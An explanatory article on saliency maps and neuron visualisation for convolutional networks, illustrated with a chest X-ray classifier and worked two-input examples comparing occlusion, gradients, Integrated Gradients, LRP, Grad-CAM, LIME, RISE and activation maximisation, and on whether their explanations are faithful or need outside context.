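# Saliency maps and neuron visualisation in convolutional networks, and whether their explanations need outside context

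## What the pictures are meant to explain

A convolutional neural network, or CNN, is a program that classifies images by sliding small learned filters over them, layer after layer. Training adjusts the filters on labelled examples until the network's outputs fit the labels, so engineers may have a network that classifies well without knowing what in an image drives its output. To find out, researchers make two kinds of picture from the trained network, saliency maps and neuron visualisations. A saliency map marks the parts of one image that mattered to one output. A neuron visualisation is a synthetic image showing what activates one component of the network.

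Interest in saliency maps and neuron visualisation grew after 2012, when a CNN named AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin in the ImageNet photo-classification contest. In the teaching text *Salience Maps*, Bau (2024) names two obstacles to understanding such a network: its computation is long and hard to follow, and its inputs are pixels, which mean little individually. The pictures also have a practical use in medicine, where software displays a heatmap beside its finding. The heatmap is meant to help a doctor notice when the bright area is in the wrong place.

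### A chest X-ray classifier

In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a 121-layer CNN on most of a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. Software had extracted the dataset's labels from radiologists' written reports. The fuller version of the network takes one X-ray, shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, and returns a probability for each of 14 findings, such as pneumonia, an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung.

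The X-ray enters the network as a grid of brightness values. The first layer holds filters, each a small block of weights. For example, a filter might have three rows and three columns, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. At every position in the image, the network multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. The sum is 0 over an even patch. Where a dark strip (brightness 0) on the left meets a bright rib (brightness 1) on the right, the sum is 3. The sums form a new grid, with high values wherever the X-ray has an edge of that kind. This grid is called a channel, and a layer has one channel for each filter.

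Further steps set negative sums to zero and shrink the grids. The next layer's filters slide over all the channels from the layer below, so they can respond to combinations of edges, and later layers can respond to combinations of those combinations. Each value in a deep layer depends on a wide area of the X-ray. In the last convolutional layer of CheXNet's design, the grid is 7 by 7, so one cell stands for a square of roughly 32 by 32 pixels. A "unit" can mean either a single neuron, which is one value in such a grid, or a whole channel.

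The network averages each channel of the last layer over its 49 cells, multiplies each average by a weight specific to the finding, and adds the results to get a class score, such as the score for pneumonia. A final formula converts the score into a probability. Explanation methods usually work on the score rather than the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) explained why in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. When a network must choose one class among many, the probability of one class can rise merely because the scores of the others fall.

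CNNs now share this work with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. On chest X-rays, CNNs have kept up. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained both kinds of network on the dataset used for CheXNet, with CheXNet's 121-layer design for the CNN. Averaged over 14 findings, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.847 for the CNN and 0.837 for the transformer. AUC is the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with the finding above a random one without it. Regulators are also still working on CNNs. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), written at the US Food and Drug Administration, sets out a framework for judging the explanations that come with medical devices, and it covers only CNN-based models.

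### The gradient

Many of the methods start from the gradient of the class score with respect to the input. If one pixel of the X-ray gets very slightly brighter while the others stay the same, the pneumonia score rises or falls a little. The change in score divided by the change in brightness is the derivative for that pixel. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 such derivatives, which together form the gradient. Backpropagation computes them all in a single backward pass through the network, so the pixels don't have to be changed one by one. These methods keep the weights fixed and treat the image as the variable, whereas training uses backpropagation to adjust the weights for a fixed set of images.

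Simonyan and colleagues argued from a simpler case that the gradient reflects each pixel's importance. If a classifier multiplied each pixel of an image I by a weight and added the results to a constant b, its score would be S(I) = w·I + b, and the size of each weight in w would be the importance of its pixel. A CNN is far more complex, but close to any given image I₀, a formula of the same form approximates its score, with the gradient at I₀ in place of w.

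The approximation holds only for small changes to the image. If the derivative at some pixel is 0.02, brightening that pixel by 0.01 adds about 0.0002 to the score. A larger change, such as blacking out the pixel or the whole lung, may not change the score in proportion.

### One image or one unit

A saliency map is meant to explain one output for one image, such as why a patient's X-ray got a high pneumonia score. Each pixel or region gets a value, called its attribution, and the map shows these values as colours. A neuron visualisation is meant to show what kind of input activates a particular unit in general. Researchers make one by activation maximisation, a search for the image that activates the unit most strongly.

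Suppose one channel of the X-ray network responds to the letter L, which technicians put on X-rays to mark the patient's left side. A visualisation of that channel might be covered in L-shaped strokes. That would be evidence that the network contains a detector for side markers, but not that the detector affected this patient's score. If a saliency map for this patient had a bright corner, it would suggest that something in the corner did affect the score. The map wouldn't show what the network detects there, which might be the letter, the glare of the metal or the black border around it.

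Researchers studied both questions from the start. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus displayed the inputs that excite individual channels, and also covered parts of a photograph to see which parts the classification depended on. Bau remarks that, in their examples, the places where individual units responded seem unrelated to the places where covering the image hurt the classification. Simonyan and colleagues used the gradient for both purposes, and explicitly distinguished the image they synthesised for a class, which isn't tied to any particular photograph, from a saliency map, which is specific to one photograph.

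Importance in a saliency map is also less definite than the word suggests. Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey the mathematics in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. They describe attribution as dividing a single prediction among the input's features, and stress that the shares depend on choices the user rarely sees, such as the baseline, a reference input (a black image, say) that represents the absence of a feature. They also distinguish an attribution from a causal effect, which is how much the prediction would change if someone intervened on the feature. The two match only under assumptions that studies seldom state.

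### Plausible, faithful, useful, true

A doctor who sees a highlighted patch on the lower left lung beside the word "pneumonia" can easily take four separate claims for granted at once, each with its own standard of comparison.

| Property of the picture | Standard of comparison | In the X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A person's expectations | The bright patch lies where a radiologist would look for pneumonia |
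| Faithful | The network's computation | The pneumonia score really depends on the bright patch |
| Useful | The same person's work without the picture | The radiologist catches more of the network's errors with the map |
| True of the world | The patient and the disease | The bright patch holds diseased lung |

Work on language defines the terms plausible and faithful most clearly. In the opinion paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the network well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and so loses something. Lago and colleagues likewise distinguish plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, but they measure plausibility by overlap with the lesion's known position.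 This merges the first and last rows of the table, which does no harm as long as the radiologist's expectation is correct.

One illustration in *CheXNet* shows how easily people can take a plausible explanation to be correct. The patient has a collapsed right lung and a chest tube. The radiologist who supplied the caption credits the network with detecting the abnormal lung. But doctors treat a collapsed lung with such a tube, and Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warn in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* that a network may learn to detect the tube instead, and then miss untreated patients, who have no tube. The lung and tube are on the same side of the chest, and a heatmap enlarged from a 7 by 7 grid may well be too coarse to separate them.

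A map can also look right but be unfaithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes the case in breast MRI where the heatmap covers the lesion, yet altering the highlighted region barely changes the prediction. A test of faithfulness therefore has to intervene on the image or the network, and agreement with a radiologist's outline is not a substitute. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested overlap and causal importance separately, measuring causal importance by covering 256 patches of each image in turn. Every vision-language model failed at least one test. The ordinary chest X-ray classifiers used as controls passed them all, so a map can be both plausible and faithful.

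The reverse failure is a map that is faithful to the network but misleading about disease. Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of images were labelled as pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. A CNN trained to identify the hospital system was correct for more than 99.9% of these images, and heatmaps showed it responding to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. For a pneumonia network, such a token is a spurious cue because it predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. A map that marked the token would be faithful and useful to an engineer looking for faults, but it would be implausible and provide no evidence about the patient's lungs.

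In the same study, an average of about 36 of the 49 cells in the last layer's grid were each enough to identify an X-ray as coming from NIH with at least 95% certainty. Traces of the hospital were spread across most of the image. A network could therefore identify the hospital from pixels inside the lungs, and a saliency map that accurately showed this would look entirely plausible.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights don't reflect how the system reached its answer, but readers who trust the sensible-looking ones would still do better. The X-ray equivalent would put a random patch on the lungs for correct findings and in a corner for wrong ones. Real maps do not appear to offer that help. Chapagai and colleagues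 measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and found nearly the same typical concentration for correct and wrong findings. At the training hospital, the CNN's maps had an AUC of 0.484 for telling correct findings from wrong ones, where guessing gives 0.5. At two hospitals in Hanoi, the AUC rose to 0.618, still below the 0.685 for the network's own confidence. Yet the maps changed completely when the researchers scrambled the network's final weights, so the maps did depend on what the network had learned.

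All four properties belong to the picture. Separately, a network is predictively reliable if its outputs match what happens in the world. This can also hold in one place and fail in another. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from its two training hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone was enough to give an AUC of 0.861.

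### What counts as context

Critics often object that these pictures explain little without context. "Context" has three meanings in this debate, and each kind of missing context needs a different remedy.

In the narrowest sense, context means relations within the image. Tomaszewska and Biecek (2024), in *Position*, give the example of two images that contain the same two triangles at different angles to each other. If the angle decides the class, a network can classify both images correctly while a heatmap marks both triangles in each and does not show the difference. They list co-presence of objects, spatial arrangement and scale as the relations that matter. On a chest X-ray, for example, a heart counts as enlarged if it is large relative to the chest, and a map that highlights the heart does not show that comparison. Showing it would take a better picture or a different kind of explanation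 drawn from the same image.

Context can also mean further evidence about the network, such as how the score changes when someone alters the bright region, which units respond there, or what a network does after training on different data. Zech and colleagues gathered the last kind of evidence by assembling training sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia, varying only how the cases were split between the two hospitals. With an even split, the network's AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With almost all the cases at Mount Sinai, it rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This comparison of several networks is good evidence that the network uses the hospital an X-ray came from to predict pneumonia, and a map of one X-ray could not provide that evidence.

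In the widest sense, outside context means knowledge of the case and the world. Zech and colleagues point out that a diagnosis of pneumonia requires clinical signs as well as an X-ray with the right shadows. Rajpurkar and colleagues note that the same shadow should be called pneumonia if the patient has had fever and a cough, and given a vaguer name otherwise; their network had no access to that history. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) hold that even a perfectly faithful account of a network needs outside premises to support a claim about how the world works.

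Sometimes the missing knowledge is mundane. A CNN in the study by Zech and colleagues separated portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error. The researchers learned why only afterwards, when they looked through the images and found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The labels of thousands of other patients showed that pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

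## How saliency maps are computed

Saliency methods compute their attributions in different ways, and the differences show up even in a network with only two inputs. Let the class score be

S(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁) + 0.5·x₂

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the step in a CNN that sets negative values to zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. The inputs x₁ and x₂ could be the brightness of two patches of an X-ray. The score rises by 1 as x₁ goes from 0 to 1, and further increases in x₁ have no effect. Each unit of x₂ adds 0.5, however large x₂ already is. The input to explain is (2, 1), which scores 1.5, and the baseline is (0, 0), which scores 0.

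### Occlusion

The simplest way to find out whether a patch matters is to cover it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and ran the network again at each position. The attribution of a patch p is the resulting drop in score:

A(p) = S(x) − S(x with p covered)

In the small network, setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score from 1.5 to 0.5, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it from 1.5 to 1, so the attributions are 1 and 0.5.

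Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the network, but it is slow. Moving a 32-pixel square in steps of 16 pixels over a 224 by 224 X-ray takes 13 × 13 = 169 runs. The map also depends on the square's size, shape and fill. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness, which is a visual judgement. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant by Zhou and colleagues that fills the square with random pixels, and Bau asks why the mask shouldn't be a blur or a circle. Training images rarely contain grey squares, so part of the drop in the network's score may come from the unfamiliar square rather than the loss of what it covers.

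Covering one patch at a time also gives odd results when the effect of one patch depends on another. Suppose the score is the larger of two inputs, max(x₁, x₂), and both are 1. Covering either input alone leaves the score unchanged, so both attributions are 0. If the score is instead the smaller input, min(x₁, x₂), covering either one reduces the score from 1 to 0, so the attributions add up to 2, twice the score.

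### The gradient and saturation

A gradient map needs only one backward pass for the whole image. Simonyan and colleagues define the value at row i and column j as

M(i, j) = the largest of |∂S/∂x(i, j, c)| over the colours c

For each pixel, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* takes the derivative of the class score with respect to the red, green and blue values, drops the signs and keeps the largest. It also uses these maps to locate objects. Because a map often covers only an object's most distinctive part, a colour-based segmentation program extends it to the rest.

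In the small network, the gradient at (2, 1) is (0, 0.5). The first derivative is 0 because increasing x₁ beyond 1 adds nothing more to the score, an effect called saturation. Yet x₁ contributes 1 of the score's 1.5 points. The gradient is correct, since making the first patch slightly darker would not change the score. But a doctor who took the map to show which patches contributed to the score would wrongly conclude that the first patch had not.

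A plain gradient also does not account for how much of a feature is present. Multiplying each derivative by the value of its input, xᵢ·∂S/∂xᵢ, corrects this. In a linear model with no constant term, these products are the exact contributions to the score. At (2, 1) they are 2 × 0 = 0 and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so gradient times input does not fix saturation. The products also depend on which brightness the software stores as zero. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images with the average subtracted, so zero meant an average pixel, not a black one. Recoding the images with black as zero, and adjusting the network to match, would change the products but not the gradient.

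Gradient maps of photographs tend to be speckled, because the derivative can change sharply between nearly identical images. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov introduced with colleagues in 2017, adds random noise ε to the image many times and averages the gradients:

SGᵢ = average over ε of ∂S(x + ε)/∂xᵢ

Averaging over N noisy copies takes N backward passes. The user chooses the size of the noise, σ. At (2, 1), the noise has to push x₁ below 1 before its derivative becomes 1. This happens in about 16% of copies with σ = 1, so x₁ gets 0.16, and in about 2% with σ = 0.5, so x₁ gets 0.02. Some versions average the absolute values instead. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network, while the absolute average is not the gradient of any function. If a pixel's derivative is +1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half, its signed average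 is 0 and its absolute average is 1.

### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to deal with saturation. The method collects gradients along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the image x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With a black baseline, the points on this line are copies of the X-ray that brighten gradually from black, and α is the fraction of full brightness. In the small network, the line runs from (0, 0) to (2, 1). The derivative for x₁ is 1 over the first half, where x₁ is below 1, and 0 over the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in x₁, which is 2, gives an attribution of 1. The derivative for x₂ is 0.5 throughout and x₂ changes by 1, so its attribution is 0.5.

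A computer replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points. If the baseline is zero and the only point is the input itself, the result equals gradient times input. With 5 points x₁ gets 0.8, and with 25 it gets 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, so one map takes as much computation as 20 to 300 plain gradients.

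The attributions have a correct total because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means they add up to S(x) − S(x′). Here, 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 − 0. Over a small step along the line, the score changes by the sum of each input's derivative times the step in that input. Adding up the steps gives the whole change in score, and the attributions are the same sum grouped by input. Gradient times input adds up to only 0.5 in this example, which is 1 too low. The occlusion drops do add up to 1.5, but only because x₁ and x₂ don't interact. In the max and min examples, where the inputs do interact, the drops added up to 0 and 2, although the score was 1 in both.

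Completeness guarantees that the attributions add up to the correct total, but it doesn't determine how that total should be divided among the inputs. Attributions of 0.75 and 0.75 would also be complete, as would 100 and −98.5. Checking the total is still useful for catching programming errors and too few steps.

The split between inputs depends on the path. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), the straight line assigns the full output of 1 to x₁, which is always the smaller input along the way. A path that raises x₁ first and then x₂ assigns it all to x₂, because the output stays at 0 until x₂ starts to rise. Both splits are complete. Averaging over every order in which the inputs could switch from baseline to actual value gives each input 0.5. This average is the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff, and the widely used SHAP methods estimate it.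 For a 100 by 100 image, a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network, and there are far too many orders to run them all.

Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these answers for min is somewhat subjective. They chose the straight line because it is the only single path that always treats two interchangeable inputs equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and give four sets of conditions that uniquely identify integrated gradients within a class of attribution methods.

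### Choosing the baseline

The baseline defines what it means for a feature to be absent. Moving it from (0, 0) to (1, 0) in the small network changes the attributions from (1, 0.5) to (0, 0.5). Increasing x₁ beyond 1 doesn't change the network's output, so x₁ gets no attribution for the rise from 1 to 2. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example with S = x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), where a baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit evenly and a baseline of (1, 0) gives it all to x₂. The results differ because each explains the change in output from a different starting point, so neither is an error.

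For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. They use black, but note that an image of pure noise also qualifies and that black may simply give cleaner pictures of edges. The formula multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of 0. On a chest X-ray, a collapsed lung appears as a dark pocket of air where there should be lung. A network could rely heavily on that pocket, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would leave it almost blank.

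Several variants address this. Expected Gradients replaces the single baseline with many images drawn from the training data and averages the results. The attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the average score on that data. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpens it step by step, so dark areas can also receive credit. Another possible baseline is an average image, but Sarpong and Commey note that the average over ImageNet is a uniform grey, which is no more like a real photograph than black is.

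### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Another group of methods keeps the single backward pass but changes what happens at each layer. Zeiler and Fergus built the deconvolutional network (deconvnet) to show which pattern in an image activates a given channel. They set all other activations in the layer to zero and run the network's steps in reverse. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, and the deconvnet puts that value back in the position it came from. It then sets negative values to zero and applies flipped versions of the network's filters.

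Simonyan and colleagues showed that a deconvnet computes nearly the same thing as a gradient, differing only at the ReLU steps. If three neurons had inputs of 5, 4 and −1 in the forward pass and receive signals of 3, −2 and 1 in the backward pass, the gradient keeps the signals at neurons that were active, giving 3, −2 and 0, while the deconvnet keeps the signals that are themselves positive, giving 3, 0 and 1.

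Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built networks without max-pooling in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), so a deconvnet had no stored positions to use. Their variant, guided backpropagation, combines the two rules by passing a signal only if it is positive and the neuron was active, which gives 3, 0 and 0. The maps are crisp and take one backward pass to compute. However, Selvaraju and colleagues show that the maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" on one photograph of a cat and a dog look almost identical, and researchers later proved mathematically why the method largely redraws the input.

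Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score itself and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's portion in turn until it reaches the pixels. If zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to neuron j (its value times the connecting weight), the basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

In layer-wise relevance propagation, a neuron with a relevance of 6 that received contributions of 3 from one input and 1 from another assigns them 4.5 and 1.5, so each layer has the same total relevance as the one above. Contributions of opposite sign can nearly cancel, which makes the shares very large. If the contributions were 3 and −2.9, the denominator, which is their sum, would be 0.1 and the shares would be 180 and −174. A common remedy adds a small number, ε, to the denominator. With ε = 0.9 the shares fall to 18 and −17.4, but they no longer add up to 6.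 The γ-rule instead gives extra weight to positive contributions. Practitioners often use different rules for different layers.

In the small network, LRP's basic rule divides 1.5 into 0.5 for x₂, 0 for x₁ and 1 for the constant term. The total is conserved, but x₁ receives none of it because the ReLU's output at (2, 1) is 0. This is a mild case of a more general result that Sarpong and Commey cite: in a ReLU network with no constant terms, LRP with the ε-rule in every layer reduces to gradient times input.

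DeepLIFT, a related method, avoids this by comparing each neuron's value with its value on a baseline and distributing the differences. But its results can depend on how the network is wired, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g give the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients assigns the two inputs 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks. DeepLIFT's standard Rescale rule assigns them 1.5 and −0.5 in f but 2 and −1 in g. Sarpong and Commey list DeepLIFT under the Rescale rule as independent of a network's wiring, which is incorrect because its values differ between f and g. Sundararajan and colleagues regard dependence on wiring as a fault, because training could settle on either wiring by chance. Someone studying the network's internal steps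 might not consider it a fault.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping, or CAM, works from the last convolutional layer, where channels tend to respond to parts of objects. It suits networks that end as CheXNet does, with a weighted sum of channel averages. If Aₖ is channel k and wₖ its weight, the map is

CAM(i, j) = Σₖ wₖ·Aₖ(i, j)

The class score is the average of this map over all its cells, plus any constant, so CAM divides the score exactly among the cells of the last layer.

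Many CNNs have further layers between the last convolution and the score. To use CAM on them, engineers have to remove those layers and retrain. In the comparison by Selvaraju and colleagues, a 16-layer network called VGG-16 misclassified 30.38% of ImageNet photographs before such a conversion and 33.40% after it. Grad-CAM avoids the conversion by estimating the weights from the gradient. With Z cells in each channel,

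αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Grad-CAM(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ·Aₖ(i, j))

Grad-CAM requires one forward pass and a partial backward pass. On a network like CheXNet, it produces the same map as CAM, except that its ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Two channels of 2 by 2 cells, [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 2]], with weights 0.8 and −0.5, have the weighted sum [[0.8, 0], [0, −1]]. The ReLU replaces the −1 with 0, so the final map is [[0.8, 0], [0, 0]], which highlights only the top left cell.

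The ReLU has discarded the −1 in the bottom right, which was larger in magnitude than any value it kept. If 0.8 and −0.5 are the final weights of a network like CheXNet, the channel averages of 0.25 and 0.5 contribute 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05 to the score. The map therefore shows a bright spot of support for the class, even though the two channels together lower its score.

Selvaraju and colleagues use the ReLU because negative values usually belong to other objects in the picture. They tested the choice by drawing a box around the bright area and comparing it with a box that people had drawn around the object. Without the ReLU, the error rate rose from 59.65% to 74.98%. This is good evidence that the ReLU helps to locate objects, but weak evidence that it makes the map more faithful, because evidence against a class is also part of the computation. A radiologist might well want to see what lowered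 the pneumonia score. Reversing the sign of the weights shows this, and gives [[0, 0], [0, 1]] in the example. Bau's version of the formula leaves out the ReLU, so two programs described as computing Grad-CAM may draw different maps.

Grad-CAM maps are coarse because they have one value per cell of the chosen layer. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to a 16 by 16 pixel square of a 224 by 224 image. Software enlarges the grid by interpolation, which makes it smooth without adding information. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the maps to outline objects, the outlines missed thin bicycles. A cell responds to an area of the image much larger than its own square, so the cause of a bright cell may lie outside the bright patch.

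Averaging the derivatives also discards their positions. In the example, the weight of 0.8 could come from four derivatives of 0.8, or from a single derivative of 3.2 in the bottom right cell and zeros elsewhere. In the second case, a small change to the top left cell of that channel would not affect the score, but Grad-CAM would still highlight that cell. HiResCAM, a later variant, would not, because it multiplies each cell by its own derivative. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use derivatives. Score-CAM uses each channel as a mask on the image and takes the channel's weight from the resulting score, while Ablation-CAM sets one channel at a time to zero and measures the drop in the score. Both require running the network once for every channel, and VGG-16 has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer.

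Selvaraju and colleagues get finer detail by multiplying the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. The combined picture shows the cat's stripes inside the cat region. Grad-CAM determines the region, but the detail comes from guided backpropagation, which barely distinguishes one class from another.

### Random masks

LIME and RISE go back to covering parts of the image, but they cover many parts at once. Each mask z is a list of ones and zeros saying which regions stay visible. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a linear formula g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ·zᵢ to the scores of the masked images by minimising

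Σ_z π(z) × (S(x masked by z) − g(z))² + a penalty for complexity

The weight π(z) is larger for masks that leave the image closer to the original, and the coefficients φᵢ are the attributions. RISE, from 2018, simply averages. If each region has probability p of staying visible and there are N masks,

RISEᵢ = (1/(N·p)) × Σ_z S(x masked by z)·zᵢ

The small network has four possible masks. Hiding both inputs gives a score of 0, showing only x₁ gives 1, showing only x₂ gives 0.5, and showing both gives 1.5. A linear formula with coefficients 1 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂ fits all four scores, so LIME without the penalty gives those values. RISE averages the scores from the masks that show each input, which gives 1.25 for x₁ (from 1 and 1.5) and 1 for x₂ (from 0.5 and 1.5).

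For a real image, both methods need a large random sample of masks, and the map changes somewhat from one sample to the next. A related method by Fong and Vedaldi instead runs a separate optimisation for each image to find a small, smooth area whose removal lowers the score most. All of these methods also need something to put in the hidden regions, which is the baseline problem again. FIDO-CA fills these regions with content from a generative model so that the altered image still looks like a photograph.

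### What the attributions measure

| Method | What the attribution measures | x₁ and x₂ at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Drop in score when this feature alone is missing | 1 and 0.5 |
| Gradient | Change in score per unit of a tiny change in the feature | 0 and 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | Rate of change multiplied by the feature's value | 0 and 0.5 |
| SmoothGrad (σ = 1) | Average rate of change over noisy copies | 0.16 and 0.5 |
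| Integrated Gradients | Share of the rise in score on the straight line from the baseline | 1 and 0.5 |
| LRP (basic rule) | Share of the score after division layer by layer | 0 and 0.5, with 1 for the constant |
| LIME (no penalty) | Coefficient in a linear formula fitted to masked copies | 1 and 0.5 |
| RISE | Average score of masked copies that show the feature | 1.25 and 1 |

At (2, 1), the gradient shows that a slight change in x₁ doesn't affect the score, while occlusion, which measures the effect of removing x₁, shows that it accounts for two thirds of the score. Both results are correct. Sarpong and Commey therefore argue that a disagreement between two maps reveals something about the network only if both use the same baseline, path and kind of perturbation.

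Such disagreements are common in practice. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photographs and found an average rank correlation of 0.254. They present this as evidence of Grad-CAM's faithfulness because guided backpropagation had a correlation of only 0.168, but 0.254 is still a weak match between two kinds of map that people often read in the same way.

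### Class, layer, sign and colour

Even with the same method, a few other settings can change the map, including which output it explains. CheXNet has an output for each of 14 findings, so one X-ray has 14 possible maps. Explaining a class's probability instead of its score makes the map depend on the scores of other classes too. In one example from Zeiler and Fergus, covering a Pomeranian's face but not the ball beside it changed the network's answer to "tennis ball". Covering the ball could therefore raise the probability of "Pomeranian" without changing its score.

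For Grad-CAM, the user also chooses the layer. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from these layers were worse at locating the object. In a 200-layer network, maps from the earlier blocks failed to locate the cat or dog. They recommend the last convolutional layer, partly because its maps usually look best. A layer chosen for that reason will tend to produce plausible maps whether or not they are faithful.

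How a saliency map handles the signs of attributions can reverse how a medical image is read. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of the lesions received positive attributions and the interiors negative ones, which they took to mean that the network focuses on the boundary. The whole lesion would have looked important if they had dropped the signs, and the map would have shown rings if they had kept only positive values. For colour photographs, the three values at each pixel must also be combined. With values of 0.3, −0.3 and 0.1, Simonyan and colleagues' rule gives 0.3, while adding them, as Sundararajan and colleagues do, gives 0.1.

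Colours have no fixed meaning in saliency maps. In the retina image, green is positive and red is negative, but for text the same paper uses red for positive and blue for negative. One figure in *Grad-CAM* shows evidence for the class in red in some panels and in blue in the occlusion panels.

Software also usually stretches each map to fill the colour range, so a map whose largest value is 0.001 can look as bright as one whose largest value is 10. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 assigned a probability above 99.99% to "airliner". The probability of "boxer" fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They regard this as a sign of robustness, but it also means that a bright map for a medical finding is no evidence that the network gave the finding a high probability, so a doctor has to read the map together with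 the score.

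## How neuron visualisations are made

Activation maximisation changes an image's pixels bit by bit to raise a unit's activation. It chooses each change using the same kind of derivative that a gradient map displays. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the method on small networks that weren't CNNs. In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied it to the class scores of a CNN trained on ImageNet.

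### Climbing the gradient

The simplest unit to maximise is a linear one. Suppose its weights are w = (3, 4), so its activation is a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Doubling an input doubles the activation, so there is no best input unless its size is limited. Erhan and colleagues therefore compare only inputs of the same length. Among inputs of length 1, (1, 0) gives 3, (0, 1) gives 4, and the best, (0.6, 0.8), gives 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. The best input is the weights scaled to the permitted length. For an edge filter in the first layer of an X-ray network, the best input is a small patch that is dark on one side and bright on the other.

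Deeper units have no such formula, so software has to search:

1. Freeze the network's weights and choose a unit.
2. Fill an image with random noise.
3. Run the network on the image, and use backpropagation to find the derivative of the unit's activation with respect to each pixel.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation: x ← x + η·∂a/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
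5. Rescale the image to the permitted length and go back to step 3, until the activation stops rising.

For the linear unit, the first step from (1, 0) with η = 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.4). Rescaling gives about (0.96, 0.29), which raises the activation from 3 to 4.04. The second step raises it to 4.56, and further steps bring it close to 5.

Most later methods replace the fixed length with a penalty R(x), called a regulariser, and a number λ that sets its strength:

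x* = the x that maximises a(x) − λ·R(x)

Simonyan and colleagues used the sum of the squared pixel values as R. For the linear unit, the best input is then w/(2λ), which is (0.6, 0.8) for λ = 2.5 and (6, 8) for λ = 0.25. Changing λ therefore changes only the picture's contrast. In a deep network, the derivatives differ from one image to the next, so changing λ can also change what the picture shows.

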